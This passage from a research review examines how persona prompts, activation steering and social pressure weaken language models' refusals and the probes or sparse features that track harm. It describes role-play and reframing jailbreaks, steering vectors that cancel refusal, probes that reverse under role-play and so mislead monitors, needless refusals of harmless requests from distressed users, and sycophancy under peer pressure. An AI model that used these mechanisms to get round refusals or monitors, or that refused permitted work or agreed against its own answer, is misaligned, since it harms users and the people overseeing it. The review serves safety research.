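Steering reverses some of these results in Llama. The persona that combines high conscientiousness with high agreeableness had a rate of 3.8% when prompted and 81.8% when steered, the highest steered rate of any persona. On requests about violence, its rate rose from 4% to 100%. Li and colleagues call this the prosocial persona paradox. The careless persona's rate fell from 41.4% to 29.5%. Across all 24 personas, the reversal is moderate and could be chance (rank correlation of −0.37), so the evidence is stronger for particular personas than for the ranking as a whole.

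Llama Guard's verdicts on steered text are more reliable here than in Zhong and Li's test, where it flagged many nearly empty replies. It agreed with the majority of three automated judges on 90.5% of 1,500 replies, and the sample replies from the conscientious, agreeable persona are fluent and on topic. When asked how to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted model declined, but the steered model began, "Plagiarism is a vital aspect of academic and professional work", and went on to list strategies.

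### Controls for strength

Steering might impose more of the persona than a prompt does, so Li and colleagues varied the steering strength for five personas in Llama. At a quarter of the normal strength, average harmful compliance was 11.3%, about half of what the same personas produce as prompts. Yet the order of the personas was almost exactly the reverse of their order as prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.90. At double the normal strength, the correlation weakened to −0.50. Five personas are very few for a rank correlation, but excessive steering strength is unlikely to explain a reversal that is clearest at the weakest setting.

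The researchers also tried to match steering and prompting by how much personality showed in ordinary conversation. Another model rated replies to 50 everyday prompts on each trait, from −2 to 2. The single steering strength that came closest to the persona prompts was 1.0, which they had already been using. The average gap in ratings across three personas was 0.22, but it was largest, at 0.41, for the conscientious, agreeable persona, which matters most here. A strength of 0.75 would have suited that persona slightly better. This looser match might explain some of the difference between 3.8% and 81.8%, but it's hard to see how it could explain most of it.

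Prompting and steering can give a model similar personalities on the surface but very different activations. In Llama, the two kinds of prompt produced similar internal states, with average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 for the personas examined. The average similarity between the system prompt and steering was just over 0.5, and it fell below 0.2 in the later layers. Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far from their normal values as prompting did. The researchers used a steering strength of 4 for some of their internal comparisons, so this difference in distance may well be smaller at the strength used in the safety test.

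### A partial explanation from geometry

Li and colleagues suggest that the conscientiousness direction in Llama happens to point away from the refusal direction. The table shows each trait's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, averaged over layers 8 to 24, and the harmful compliance that results from steering towards either end of the trait.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high | Steered low |
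|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The sign of the cosine correctly predicts which end is more dangerous for four of the five traits, and the exception, extraversion, has a cosine close to zero. If the refusal direction stays roughly the same from layer to layer, the cosines for conscientiousness and agreeableness add up to a push of about 2.6 away from refusal over the eight steered layers. The gap between harmful and harmless requests along that direction grows from 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24, so a push of 2.6 could cancel a good part of it. Zhong and Li's vector could do the same, if the rough figure of 2.7 is right.

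But the explanation accounts for only some of the results in the table. Steering towards low conscientiousness moves activations towards refusal, which should have reduced harmful compliance, but compliance rose from 3.8% in the neutral condition to 29.5%. Steering towards either end of every trait raised compliance, and only high neuroticism kept it below 10%. Steering Llama along almost any personality direction seems to damage refusal, with the angle affecting how badly.

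Other researchers find similar damage from vectors unrelated to harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same problem with vectors built from benign data for purposes such as making a model format its output as JSON. These vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of benign ones, which looks more like the model failing to recognise harm than recognising it and failing to refuse. A formatting vector contains no persona, so it would be a good control for persona steering, but neither of the persona studies used one.

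The geometric account also applies mainly to Llama. Steering barely affected Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B. Whatever the persona, harmful compliance stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% in Gemma and between 1.5% and 5.2% in Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the steering was too weak. They gave each trait vector a length of one in every model and matched its strength to prompting only in Llama, but models differ in the scale of their activations. Before rescaling, Zhong and Li's compliant vector had a length of 4.9 in Llama and 36.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. If Gemma and the newer Qwen models are similar to Qwen2.5-7B, a vector of length one would have little effect on them.

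The paradox seems to occur in two models besides Llama. In Qwen3.5-9B, the conscientious, agreeable persona gave 7.5% as a prompt and 23.5% under steering. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, the same persona gave 6.3% as a prompt and 51.2% under steering at the usual strength, though the steered figure comes from only half of the subject areas. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear paradox.

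### Personas that come back during the reply

A steering vector usually stays the same throughout a reply, whereas the model can draw afresh on a written persona in its context for each new word. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) describe a possible effect of this difference in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, passes information from token to token in a running state that it updates, rather than using attention as a transformer does.

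Role-play prompts succeeded as attacks on this model 81.5% of the time. Bosco and Srinivasan reduced this to 30.0% by amplifying the refusal direction throughout the reply whenever a probe classified the prompt as harmful. The same method worked much better against an attack that dictates how the reply must begin, reducing its success rate from 98.0% to 5.0%.

The replies to the role-play prompts suggest why. With refusal amplified, 169 of 200 opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13, but 28 then visibly drifted back into helping. Bosco and Srinivasan think that the persona re-forms from the context as the model writes. They infer this from the text and didn't track the persona inside the model, so the drift could have another cause. This failure occurs late in the reply, whereas the one in Zhong and Li's experiment occurs late in the stack of layers. A reading at the answer-start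 tokens could therefore look normal even if the model later drifts back into helping.

Amplifying refusal more strongly only made the generated text degenerate, so the researchers tried a second direction. They measured how adding the role-play text to a harmful request changes the model's activations, called this change the persona direction, and suppressed it. The table shows attack success for Falcon-Mamba and for the transformer Mistral-7B, which was tested with a stronger persona prompt.

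| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Amplify refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona does almost nothing by itself, but it makes amplifying refusal far more effective. However, the combination failed in two other non-transformer models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and only reduced the success rate of ordinary role-play attacks on Mistral from 86.0% to 51.0%.

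The angle between the persona and refusal directions helps explain where the combination can work. Bosco and Srinivasan measured this angle in a layer's own output and in the residual stream.

| Model | Place of reading | Cosine of persona with refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, Falcon3-Mamba | Layer's own output | −0.30 |
| RWKV-6 | Layer's own output | −0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | −0.11 |
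| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | +0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Residual stream | +0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream | +0.52 to +0.65 |

Where the researchers measured the cosine between persona and refusal explains much of why personas seem to oppose refusal in non-transformers and accompany it in transformers. In the transformers, the cosine is close to zero at the attention output. The difference matters in practice because suppressing the persona in Mistral's residual stream also cancels most of the added refusal, and the combined treatment there left attack success at 100%.

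The positive cosine in Llama's residual stream also conflicts with Zhong and Li's figure of −0.180 for the same model. The two "persona directions" come from different contrasts: one separates instructions to answer from instructions to refuse, and the other captures what a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request. A role-play prompt may itself be suspicious enough to raise the refusal signal. The angle between the persona and refusal directions therefore varies within a model, so a claim about it needs to specify the persona and the site where the angle was measured.

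### How far steering stands in for an instruction

The best theoretical case for treating the two as equivalent comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). On this account, a model holds a degree of belief in some concept $c$, such as "I am playing a warm character", and both methods change it. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \log \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid \text{not } c)}.$$

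Steering changes the first term on the right, the model's starting belief, and text in the prompt contributes the second. The theory predicts that the two effects add, and they did in experiments that varied both the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of steering. If the theory held for personas and refusal, a steering vector of the right strength could replace an instruction.

Steering can nearly replace prompting when the goal is to change the style of a reply. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how strongly a target trait came through. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A steering vector can make a model sound warm, but it is a poor way to bring in everything the model knows about a particular person.

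Refusal seems to depend on knowledge of how a particular kind of person would behave. Li and colleagues gave their narcissistic and Machiavellian personas identical trait profiles, so the steering vectors were also identical, and both produced 59.8% harmful compliance in Llama. The prompts also named the two characters, and with prompting the rates in Llama were 35.0% for the narcissistic persona and 23.5% for the Machiavellian one. In Gemma the order reversed, with 39.9% for the narcissistic persona and 51.3% for the Machiavellian one. A prompted model can likewise infer that a kind, conscientious person wouldn't help with a crime. The steering vector for those traits came from contrasting sentences and may mostly carry thoroughness and willingness to help.

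Prompts and vectors also differ in how strongly they act on each token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under a steering instruction, ran them again without the instruction, and compared the activations at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Suppose an instruction shifts four tokens by 6, 0, 0 and 2. Ordinary steering with the same average adds 2 to each, which is too little at the first token and too much at the next two. If the model's choice between refusing and helping depends on one of those tokens, the two methods could easily have opposite effects.

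More faithful imitations are possible. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models that set the steering strength separately at each token, and these outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, found that the effects of a persona and a task are close to additive at the last prompt token and the first two tokens of the reply, in early and middle layers of three small models. Replacing the real activations there with the sum barely changed the models' predictions. A vector taken from a real persona instruction and added only at those tokens would be a much better substitute than one added everywhere, or at layer 20. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that steering the perceived user at one layer changed refusal more than prompting did, but a stronger effect isn't evidence of a better substitute.

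The removal experiments give perhaps the clearest reason not to assume that steering works like a written persona. When researchers had just added the persona as a vector, deleting its direction restored nearly all of Llama's refusals. When the persona was written into the prompt, suppressing its direction lowered attack success by only 2 points in Falcon-Mamba and 1 point in Mistral. The models and methods differ, and the written prompts contained more than a persona, but a written persona evidently does more than add one removable vector. Steering can therefore show that a persona can reduce refusal through a given mechanism. To test whether an instruction uses that mechanism, researchers have to keep the instruction in the prompt and edit the activations it produces. For supportive personas, the choice of method could reverse the conclusion, since Li and colleagues' warm persona gave 72.3%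 harmful compliance in Llama under steering and 2.7% as a prompt.

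## How the model's picture of the user changes refusal

A persona instruction can change the model's picture of its user (the user persona) as well as the character the model plays. A system prompt with instructions to be warm and validating suggests that users need comfort, and a model might trust such people more. The same request could then look innocent because of who seems to be making it, even if the model's attitude to harm hadn't changed.

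In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues changed Llama 2 13B chat's picture of its user without giving the model itself a new role. Their results are the main evidence for the charitable reading account.

### Describing a user and steering towards one

Llama refused every AdvBench request in its original wording, so the researchers had another language model rewrite the requests to sound less suspicious. Llama then answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of the 100 rewritten requests in the test set.

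They introduced each user persona in two ways. For the prompted version, they put about 100 first-person statements before the request, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious user. For steering, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions and subtracted the model's activations for one answer from those for the other. They added the average difference to every token at layer 13 of 40, or subtracted it to steer away from the persona. A user who prefers coffee to tea served as a control. These are the response rates, so higher numbers mean fewer refusals:

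| User persona | Prompted | Steered towards | Steered away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Power-avoidant | 39% | 41% | 35% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Power-seeking | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Prefers coffee | 42% | 45% | 40% |

Steering away from "selfish" had the largest effect, with a response rate of 53%, compared with 42% for steering away from refusal itself. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and the coffee vector raised responses more than any of the vectors for good users did. These are reasons to doubt the smaller effects. The 53% is too large to dismiss for the same reasons, but it is also the best result from many conditions.

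About a tenth of the rewritten requests were no longer harmful, and the unmodified model answered all of them. With those requests excluded, steering away from "selfish" raised the response rate from about 30% to about 50%.

At layer 13, the selfish vector had a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so subtracting one is close to subtracting the other. The refusal vector came from yes-or-no questions about whether the model sees fit to respond. Arditi and colleagues' direction, which came from real requests, was far more effective at turning refusal off, so the 42% probably reflects a weak refusal vector rather than an unusually strong effect of the user persona.

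Describing the user as virtuous did little to raise the answer rate. Altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding users got answers 35% to 39% of the time, and only the curious user did clearly better than the baseline. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats people who announce their own goodness as suspicious. That may be right, but it's also unusual to open a conversation with a hundred statements about oneself. Llama answered only about 30% of the harmless requests when the statements described an unlawful user, and about 10% when they described a man. It seems unlikely that the model treated men as more suspicious than criminals, so some of these refusals must be a reaction to the unusual prompt.

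A smaller test in Gemma 7B gave mixed results. The model answered more often when steered towards an altruistic user than when steered away from one (81% against 64%), but the same happened with a power-seeking user (79% against 58%) and with the coffee drinker (78% against 58%).

### How Patchscopes turn activations into text

To test whether steering only bypasses a late safeguard, without changing how the model interprets anything, the researchers skipped later layers and took the first word of the reply from an intermediate one. The response rate rose from 39% to 56% when they counted a request as answered if any layer after 13 gave a harmful reply. Different requests got through at different layers, whereas persona steering tended to work on the same requests wherever they applied it. They took this difference as a sign that the user persona does more than bypass a safeguard.

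They then used Patchscopes to get a text description of what the steered activations represent. They first ran the model on a source prompt, such as a harmful request, and saved the last token's activation at layer 13. Next, they wrote a target prompt that asks for a description and has placeholder tokens for the thing to be described. Finally, they ran the target prompt, replaced the placeholders' activations at layer 3 with the saved one, and let the model generate the description.

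When the source was the neutral phrase "They are likely to", steering away from "selfish" produced text about people who ask for permission and protect personal information. Steering towards it produced text about people who "try to sell you something or ask for your personal information". When the source was a harmful request, steering away from "selfish" produced text that gave the user innocent motives. For a request to write misinformation about a current event, for example, the text described a user who wanted a "fictional study" as a thought experiment for readers.

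To get a number, the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad":

$$m = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}.$$

They subtracted the score $m$ without steering from the score with it. For example, if steering changes the two probabilities from 0.02 and 0.03 to 0.06 and 0.02, $m$ rises by 0.7, from −0.2 to 0.5. The model leaned more towards "good" when they steered away from "selfish" than when they steered towards it.

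This fits charitable reading, but the free-text descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers added the vector at layer 13 and copied the activation from that same layer, so they copied the original activation plus the vector before any later layer had combined the two. The vector still produced descriptions of considerate people when the neutral phrase contained no request, so the descriptions may partly be translations of the vector. They show that the vector represents something like "a well-meaning person" in the model, which a separate true-or-false test about the user also supports, but not that the model reinterpreted the request while answering it.

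Some of the good intent the model attributed to users was also already in their requests. One user asked how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing any trademarks, and the model described a user who wanted to respect intellectual property, which nearly restates the request.

### Intent inferred from conversations

People rarely start a conversation by describing their character, so a model usually has to infer who they are. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 50,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts to train an encoder that compresses a conversation's final activation into 128 numbers. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, then gave a second copy of the model only the questions and those numbers. Training adjusted the encoder until the copy gave the same answers as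 the first. The numbers therefore hold much of what the model needs to describe its user, and researchers can edit them and write them back into the model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction representing the user's intent, from adversarial to benign, predicted refusal on 390 prompts. For a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered prompt, the direction ranked them correctly 94% of the time. Pushing the model's representation of intent towards benign cut refusal of StrongREJECT requests from 98% to 62%. Random pushes of the same size and a push on the user's perceived gender both lowered it to 87%, so about 25 points of the 36-point drop are specific to intent.

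But a harmful request is evidence of bad intent, and often the only evidence in the prompt, so a direction that tracked the request's harmfulness would rank these prompts in much the same way as one that tracked the user's intent. The steering result has the same ambiguity, because making the user seem benign may also make the request seem benign. Holmov and colleagues describe the request as fixed, but steering may change how the model represents it even though the wording stays the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing harmful requests that seem well-intentioned, or harmless ones that seem ill-intentioned.

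Holmov and colleagues also found that the model represents traits a user declares differently from traits it infers. Probes trained on short self-descriptions scored 0.99 on similar self-descriptions but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The score gives each category equal weight, and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. This difference could explain why telling Llama 2 that the user was altruistic had so little effect. It's also a problem for the 2024 study's steering vectors, which came from self-descriptions and may not match the picture of the user that a model infers from conversation.

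It is unclear how many separate parts the model's picture of the user has. In Holmov and colleagues' models, the directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and friendliness were nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.91. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, divides the user persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than one generic user direction. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predict whether a model refuses an individual prompt. Interventions along these directions changed the model's inferred profile of the user, but that does not by itself show that they changed refusal.

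This distinction matters for personas because a model with only one direction, from hostile to friendly, could represent users as well-intentioned just because they are pleasant. With separate subspaces, it could represent a user as upset and friendly without inferring anything about what they plan to do.

Larger, more recent models also treat users differently. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests from 280 user identities through a coding tool. Famous AI researchers got about the same rate of outright refusal as ordinary users, but some individuals got quite different replies. Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, received 8.1 points more substantive help and 7.3 points less suspicion than the average ordinary user. Emily Bender received 13 points less help and 14 points more suspicion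 than that average. A repeat with GLM-5.2 found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

Zhong and colleagues would have missed most of this if they had measured only refusal rates. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't have been enough either, since it explicitly mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials across the main experiments. They didn't look at activations, so they can't tell whether Claude interpreted the requests more charitably or simply gave some people more help.

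### Distress and needless refusals

A model can also refuse more when the user expresses distress. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added first-person statements of distress to harmless and harmful requests without otherwise changing them. The share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with harmful requests stayed close to zero.

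In one example, the user asked how to write a compelling story that may resemble a deception. Llama gave step-by-step advice when the user began by describing calm thoughts. When the user described racing thoughts and deep distress, Llama declined and suggested a mental health professional. Both versions open with a statement about feelings, so in this case at least, the extra text alone can't explain the refusal.

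At the last token before the reply, the distress also shifted the model's representations of harmless requests towards refusal, by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. It hardly moved those of harmful requests. Miao and colleagues used sparse features to estimate this shift and subtracted it. Subtracting the estimated amount lowered needless refusals from 22.9% to 18.8% in Qwen and from 21.4% to 20.8% in Llama, so most of the effect remained in Qwen.

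Multiplying the correction by 10 in Qwen and 20 in Llama worked much better, cutting needless refusals to 7.3% in both models. But in Llama that is far below the 18.2% for calm users, so at that strength the correction must also be removing refusals that have nothing to do with distress.

The experiment doesn't reveal how the model pictured the distressed user. It may have considered the person vulnerable and the request therefore riskier, or emotional language may have pushed it towards a supportive reply that left no room for the question. A count of unanswered requests includes both outright refusals and sympathetic replies that ignore the question. Either way, treating a user more sympathetically doesn't have to mean complying more. (Emotional vulnerability over a long conversation and social pressure added to a request may have different effects.)

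### When a charitable reading is correct

Suppose someone asks how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. If they explain that a toddler has just swallowed some, refusing puts the child at greater risk than answering quickly and giving the number of a poison line. If they wrote earlier that they want to die, the same question calls for a very different reply. A model that responds differently to these two users is using the context as it should and hasn't lost its ability to recognize harm.

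How much a stated purpose should count depends on who would state it:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad intent} \mid s)}{P(\text{good intent} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{bad intent})}{P(\text{good intent})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{bad intent})}{P(s \mid \text{good intent})}.$$

If 1 in 20 people making a request intends harm, the odds of harmful intent are 1 to 19. If 20% of innocent askers and 2% of harmful ones would mention a toddler, then a mention lowers the odds to 1 to 190. But if 10% of innocent askers and 20% of harmful ones would volunteer that they are good people, then saying so raises the odds to 1 to 9.5, so it can be reasonable to distrust such a claim. The severity of the harm matters too, because even a small chance of bad intent may be too high when the request concerns a weapon that could kill thousands.

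By this standard, the more charitable view of users in the steering experiments is a mistake. Subtracting a "selfish" vector adds no evidence about the user, so it doesn't justify kinder assumptions about their motives. Neither does a system prompt that only asks the model to be warm. A system prompt stating that all users are verified clinicians does provide evidence, as long as the developer really checks.

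The model may still register the danger and misjudge only this user, as could have happened in Chowdhury and colleagues' professional role-plays, so it seems wrong to call this mistake lost recognition. An experiment could test this by pairing each harmful request with two stated purposes, one that lowers the risk and one that sounds equally benign but doesn't. A model that reads context well should become more willing to help only in the first case. If a supportive persona makes it equally willing in both, the persona has damaged its judgement of purpose. Measuring the model's internal representation of harm at the request would then show whether recognition failed as well.

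However, many requests to a supportive companion carry risks that don't depend on the user's motive. A model could correctly judge that the user who drinks every night to hold off flashbacks doesn't intend to hurt anyone, and still do serious harm by helping. A monitor that looked only for adversarial intent wouldn't flag this user. Charitable reading most naturally explains why a model might help someone who could be a threat to others.

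## Probes and sparse features under personas and social pressure

A model could represent its user as well-meaning and still represent the request as dangerous. To test whether a persona or social pressure changes the representation of danger, researchers build probes or identify sparse features in ordinary conversations, then measure them again while the model plays a role or faces disagreement. The readings weaken in some experiments and reverse in others, so that harmful content scores above harmless content, or false answers above true ones.

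### A preference that reverses under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues built a linear probe for preference rather than harm. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and used the choices to fit a score for each task. They then trained the probe to predict the scores from the activation at the token that closes the user's message. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 on new tasks, and at 0.83 on tasks from topics excluded from training.

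Such a probe could be detecting either a descriptive or an evaluative representation. A descriptive representation encodes a property of the task, such as that it involves poison or would hurt somebody. An evaluative representation encodes how good or bad the task is for the character the model is playing. The default Assistant avoids harmful tasks, so it evaluates tasks it recognizes as harmful as bad. A villain who likes a plan because it would hurt people also has to recognize the harm, but evaluates the plan as good.

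To test whether the probe tracks an evaluation, the researchers kept the task the same and changed the preference. When they told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). In a stricter test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, such as the one saying whether the character finds talks on AI fascinating or dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. This is good evidence that the probe does track an evaluation.

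The researchers then took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied replies that carried out the requests. They read the probe at the end of each reply, once with no persona and once with a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty. To control for wording, they used another probe trained on a text-encoding model's output. The table shows the average score for harmful content minus the average score for the paired harmless content.

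| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Changed valuation predicts this reversal. The encoder's gap also shrank by more than two thirds, so the villain's wording probably explains some of the change, but it doesn't explain the reversal. The encoder probe could have reversed too, since an instruction to lie reversed its ranking of true and false statements.

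The evidence for a reversal is much weaker at the end of the user's message, where the model decides whether to refuse. The evil persona cleanly reverses the probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks only in Gemma, and only after a reply that already carries out the request. Before the reply begins, the persona narrows the gap towards zero, but harmful tasks still score worse than harmless ones. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrows without reversing at both positions.

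Evaluating harm favourably also wasn't enough to stop Gemma refusing. In a separate steering test, it complied with none of the harmful requests under the evil prompt alone. Adding the preference direction at 3% of the activations' usual size raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% when the same direction was added under the Assistant persona. This shows that a more favourable evaluation can override refusal and that a persona can make the override easier, though the evil prompt alone evidently didn't shift the evaluation far enough.

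It's also unclear how much the model depends on this direction. Deleting it changed only 1% to 2% of Gemma's choices between tasks, while deleting a random direction changed 4% to 25%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over many other directions.

None of Gilg and colleagues' personas was supportive. The most useful one for comparison is Aura, a character who believes it has feelings and prefers reflective conversation. Its prompt doesn't mention harm, yet it shrank the gap between harmful and harmless content in every harm test, without reversing it. A persona can therefore weaken the probe's reading without being malicious. The probe alone doesn't show whether Aura minds harm less or whether the prompt shifted all the activations to a region where the probe works less well.

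The encoder is a different model from Gemma, so it also can't show whether Gemma still recognized the harm. That would require a harmfulness reading from the same runs.

### When a role changes what a probe measures

A probe's reading can also reverse because the direction no longer represents what it did when researchers found it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then added a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives some false answers. After this exchange, the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

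These probes may have learned to detect the answer that fits the conversation, which is normally also the true or ethical one. So the researchers retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples included, to make it ignore the game. It still reversed during role-play. After a conversation in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones, while true answers to basic science questions still scored higher than false ones. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%.

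The role seems to matter more than the subject. When the researchers replayed an argument between two AI characters about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Openly fictional science-fiction stories changed the readings much less.

If harm probes behave like this, a persona might distort their readings only on subjects close to the role. For example, a companion character might distort the reading for a question about drinking to cope but not for one about explosives. Researchers who checked the probe only on explosives would then trust it on subjects where it no longer worked. This remains a guess, because Lampinen and colleagues tested ethics only on opposite day and with the simpler kind of probe. Still, it's a good reason to test a harm probe on subjects close to the persona's role, especially if the probe will be used as a monitor.

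### Safety features held below their threshold

Sparse features can show in more detail how a reading fades. On any prompt, about 99% of a model's features are inactive. Most are irrelevant to the prompt, but some may be relevant and suppressed by other features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) introduces a score called counterfactual activation potential (CAP) to find the suppressed ones.

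They used transcoders, in which a feature $f$ becomes active when the residual stream $x$ matches the feature's encoder vector $e_f$ closely enough. Each active feature $s$ adds its own vector $d_s$ to the stream, so it changes the input to $f$ in proportion to

$$w_{s \to f} = d_s \cdot e_f.$$

A negative $w$ means that $s$ suppresses $f$. Suppose most of the model raises a feature's input by 9, its suppressors lower that input by 6, and the feature needs an input of 4 to become active. The input ends up at 3, so the feature stays inactive. A list of active features would omit it, just as if nothing had raised its input.

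The score multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \text{SC}(f).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the drive, or how well the average residual stream matches $e_f$, and $\gamma$ is the total suppression from active features. The $z$ means each is expressed relative to the other candidate features. Safety criticality (SC) is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when researchers set the feature to zero.

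The formula doesn't quite do what Swain and Dutta want. They measure the drive after the suppressors have acted on the stream, so the drive in the example is 3, not 9. Heavy suppression therefore lowers one factor as it raises another. A feature well below average on both drive and suppression can also get a high score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Testing every feature would take too long, so they filtered first. Of the 35,831 features in Qwen3-8B that were active on at least one prompt, they kept the 50 that were most reliably more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. This method finds features that are active during refusals and that an attack might then suppress.

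Next they tested whether refusal depends on these features. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, 78% to 100% of the candidate features turned at least one refusal into compliance when set to zero. One refusal is a lenient threshold, but removing just one of the strongest features reversed 53.8% of refusals in Qwen3-8B and 82.5% in Gemma-3-4B-IT.

Swain and Dutta tested how jailbreaks affect the features. They had another model reframe refused requests, for example as fiction or educational material, until the target complied, and compared each feature's activity before and after. The table shows the result for the highest-scoring feature in each of three chat models, and how many of the ten features they list lost activity.

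| Model | Suppression after reframing | Change in activity | Features that lost activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.0 times as strong | −80% | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 times as strong | −60% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 2.3 times as strong | −33% | 6 of 10 |

Some of this fall is probably an artefact of how they chose the prompts. They took the requests on which each feature was most active, and almost any rewording would tend to lower such extreme activity. Rewordings that the model still refused would make a good comparison. The most important feature for refusal also doesn't always become less active. In Gemma, removing that feature reversed 82.5% of refusals, yet it became 16% more active under the jailbreaks.

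Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressors without changing the prompt. Raising them to four times their normal activity, about the most that the jailbreaks produced, turned 18% of refusals into compliance. Raising them to eight times normal turned 29%, compared with 5% when random features from the same layers were amplified equally. This kind of suppression can therefore defeat refusal, though the suppressors also affect other parts of the model, which may account for some of the change.

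The opposite edit, restoring one feature or weakening its suppressors after a successful jailbreak, rarely brought the refusal back. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal is spread over many features. Alternatively, the fall in any single feature may accompany a successful jailbreak without doing much to cause it.

These features may not detect risk. All 50 candidates in Qwen3-8B are in the last seven of its 36 layers, and about half are in the last one. A feature in the last layer can only influence the next word, so it is more likely to help write a refusal than to recognize danger. The researchers also set features to zero only from the last prompt token onwards, when the model had already processed the request. The results are therefore better evidence for a failure late in the model than for lost recognition. In Gemma-2-2B, however, removing an earlier feature, at layer 9 of 26, reversed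 65% of refusals.

No prompt in these experiments assigned the model a persona, though reframing a request as fiction resembles role-play.

### Peer pressure and ordinary reasoning

Similarly, social pressure might cause sycophancy by activating features that make a model agree, or by suppressing the features it would otherwise use to reach its own answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that the model could answer confidently. They added statements from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer.

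By the researchers' internal measure, the model moved to that answer on about 76% of questions. A probe trained to read the correct answer from unpressured activations was right only 18.75% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. It was right 1.5% of the time when the researchers presented the statements as the model's own earlier turns. The probe now pointed to wrong answers rather than giving random readings.

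On 50 of the questions, the researchers identified the 100 sparse features at layer 19 that pressure had changed most and reset them to their normal averages. They then measured how the model's answer probabilities changed, in percentage points:

| Features reset | Suggested wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that had risen | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Those that had fallen | −15.6 | +1.8 |
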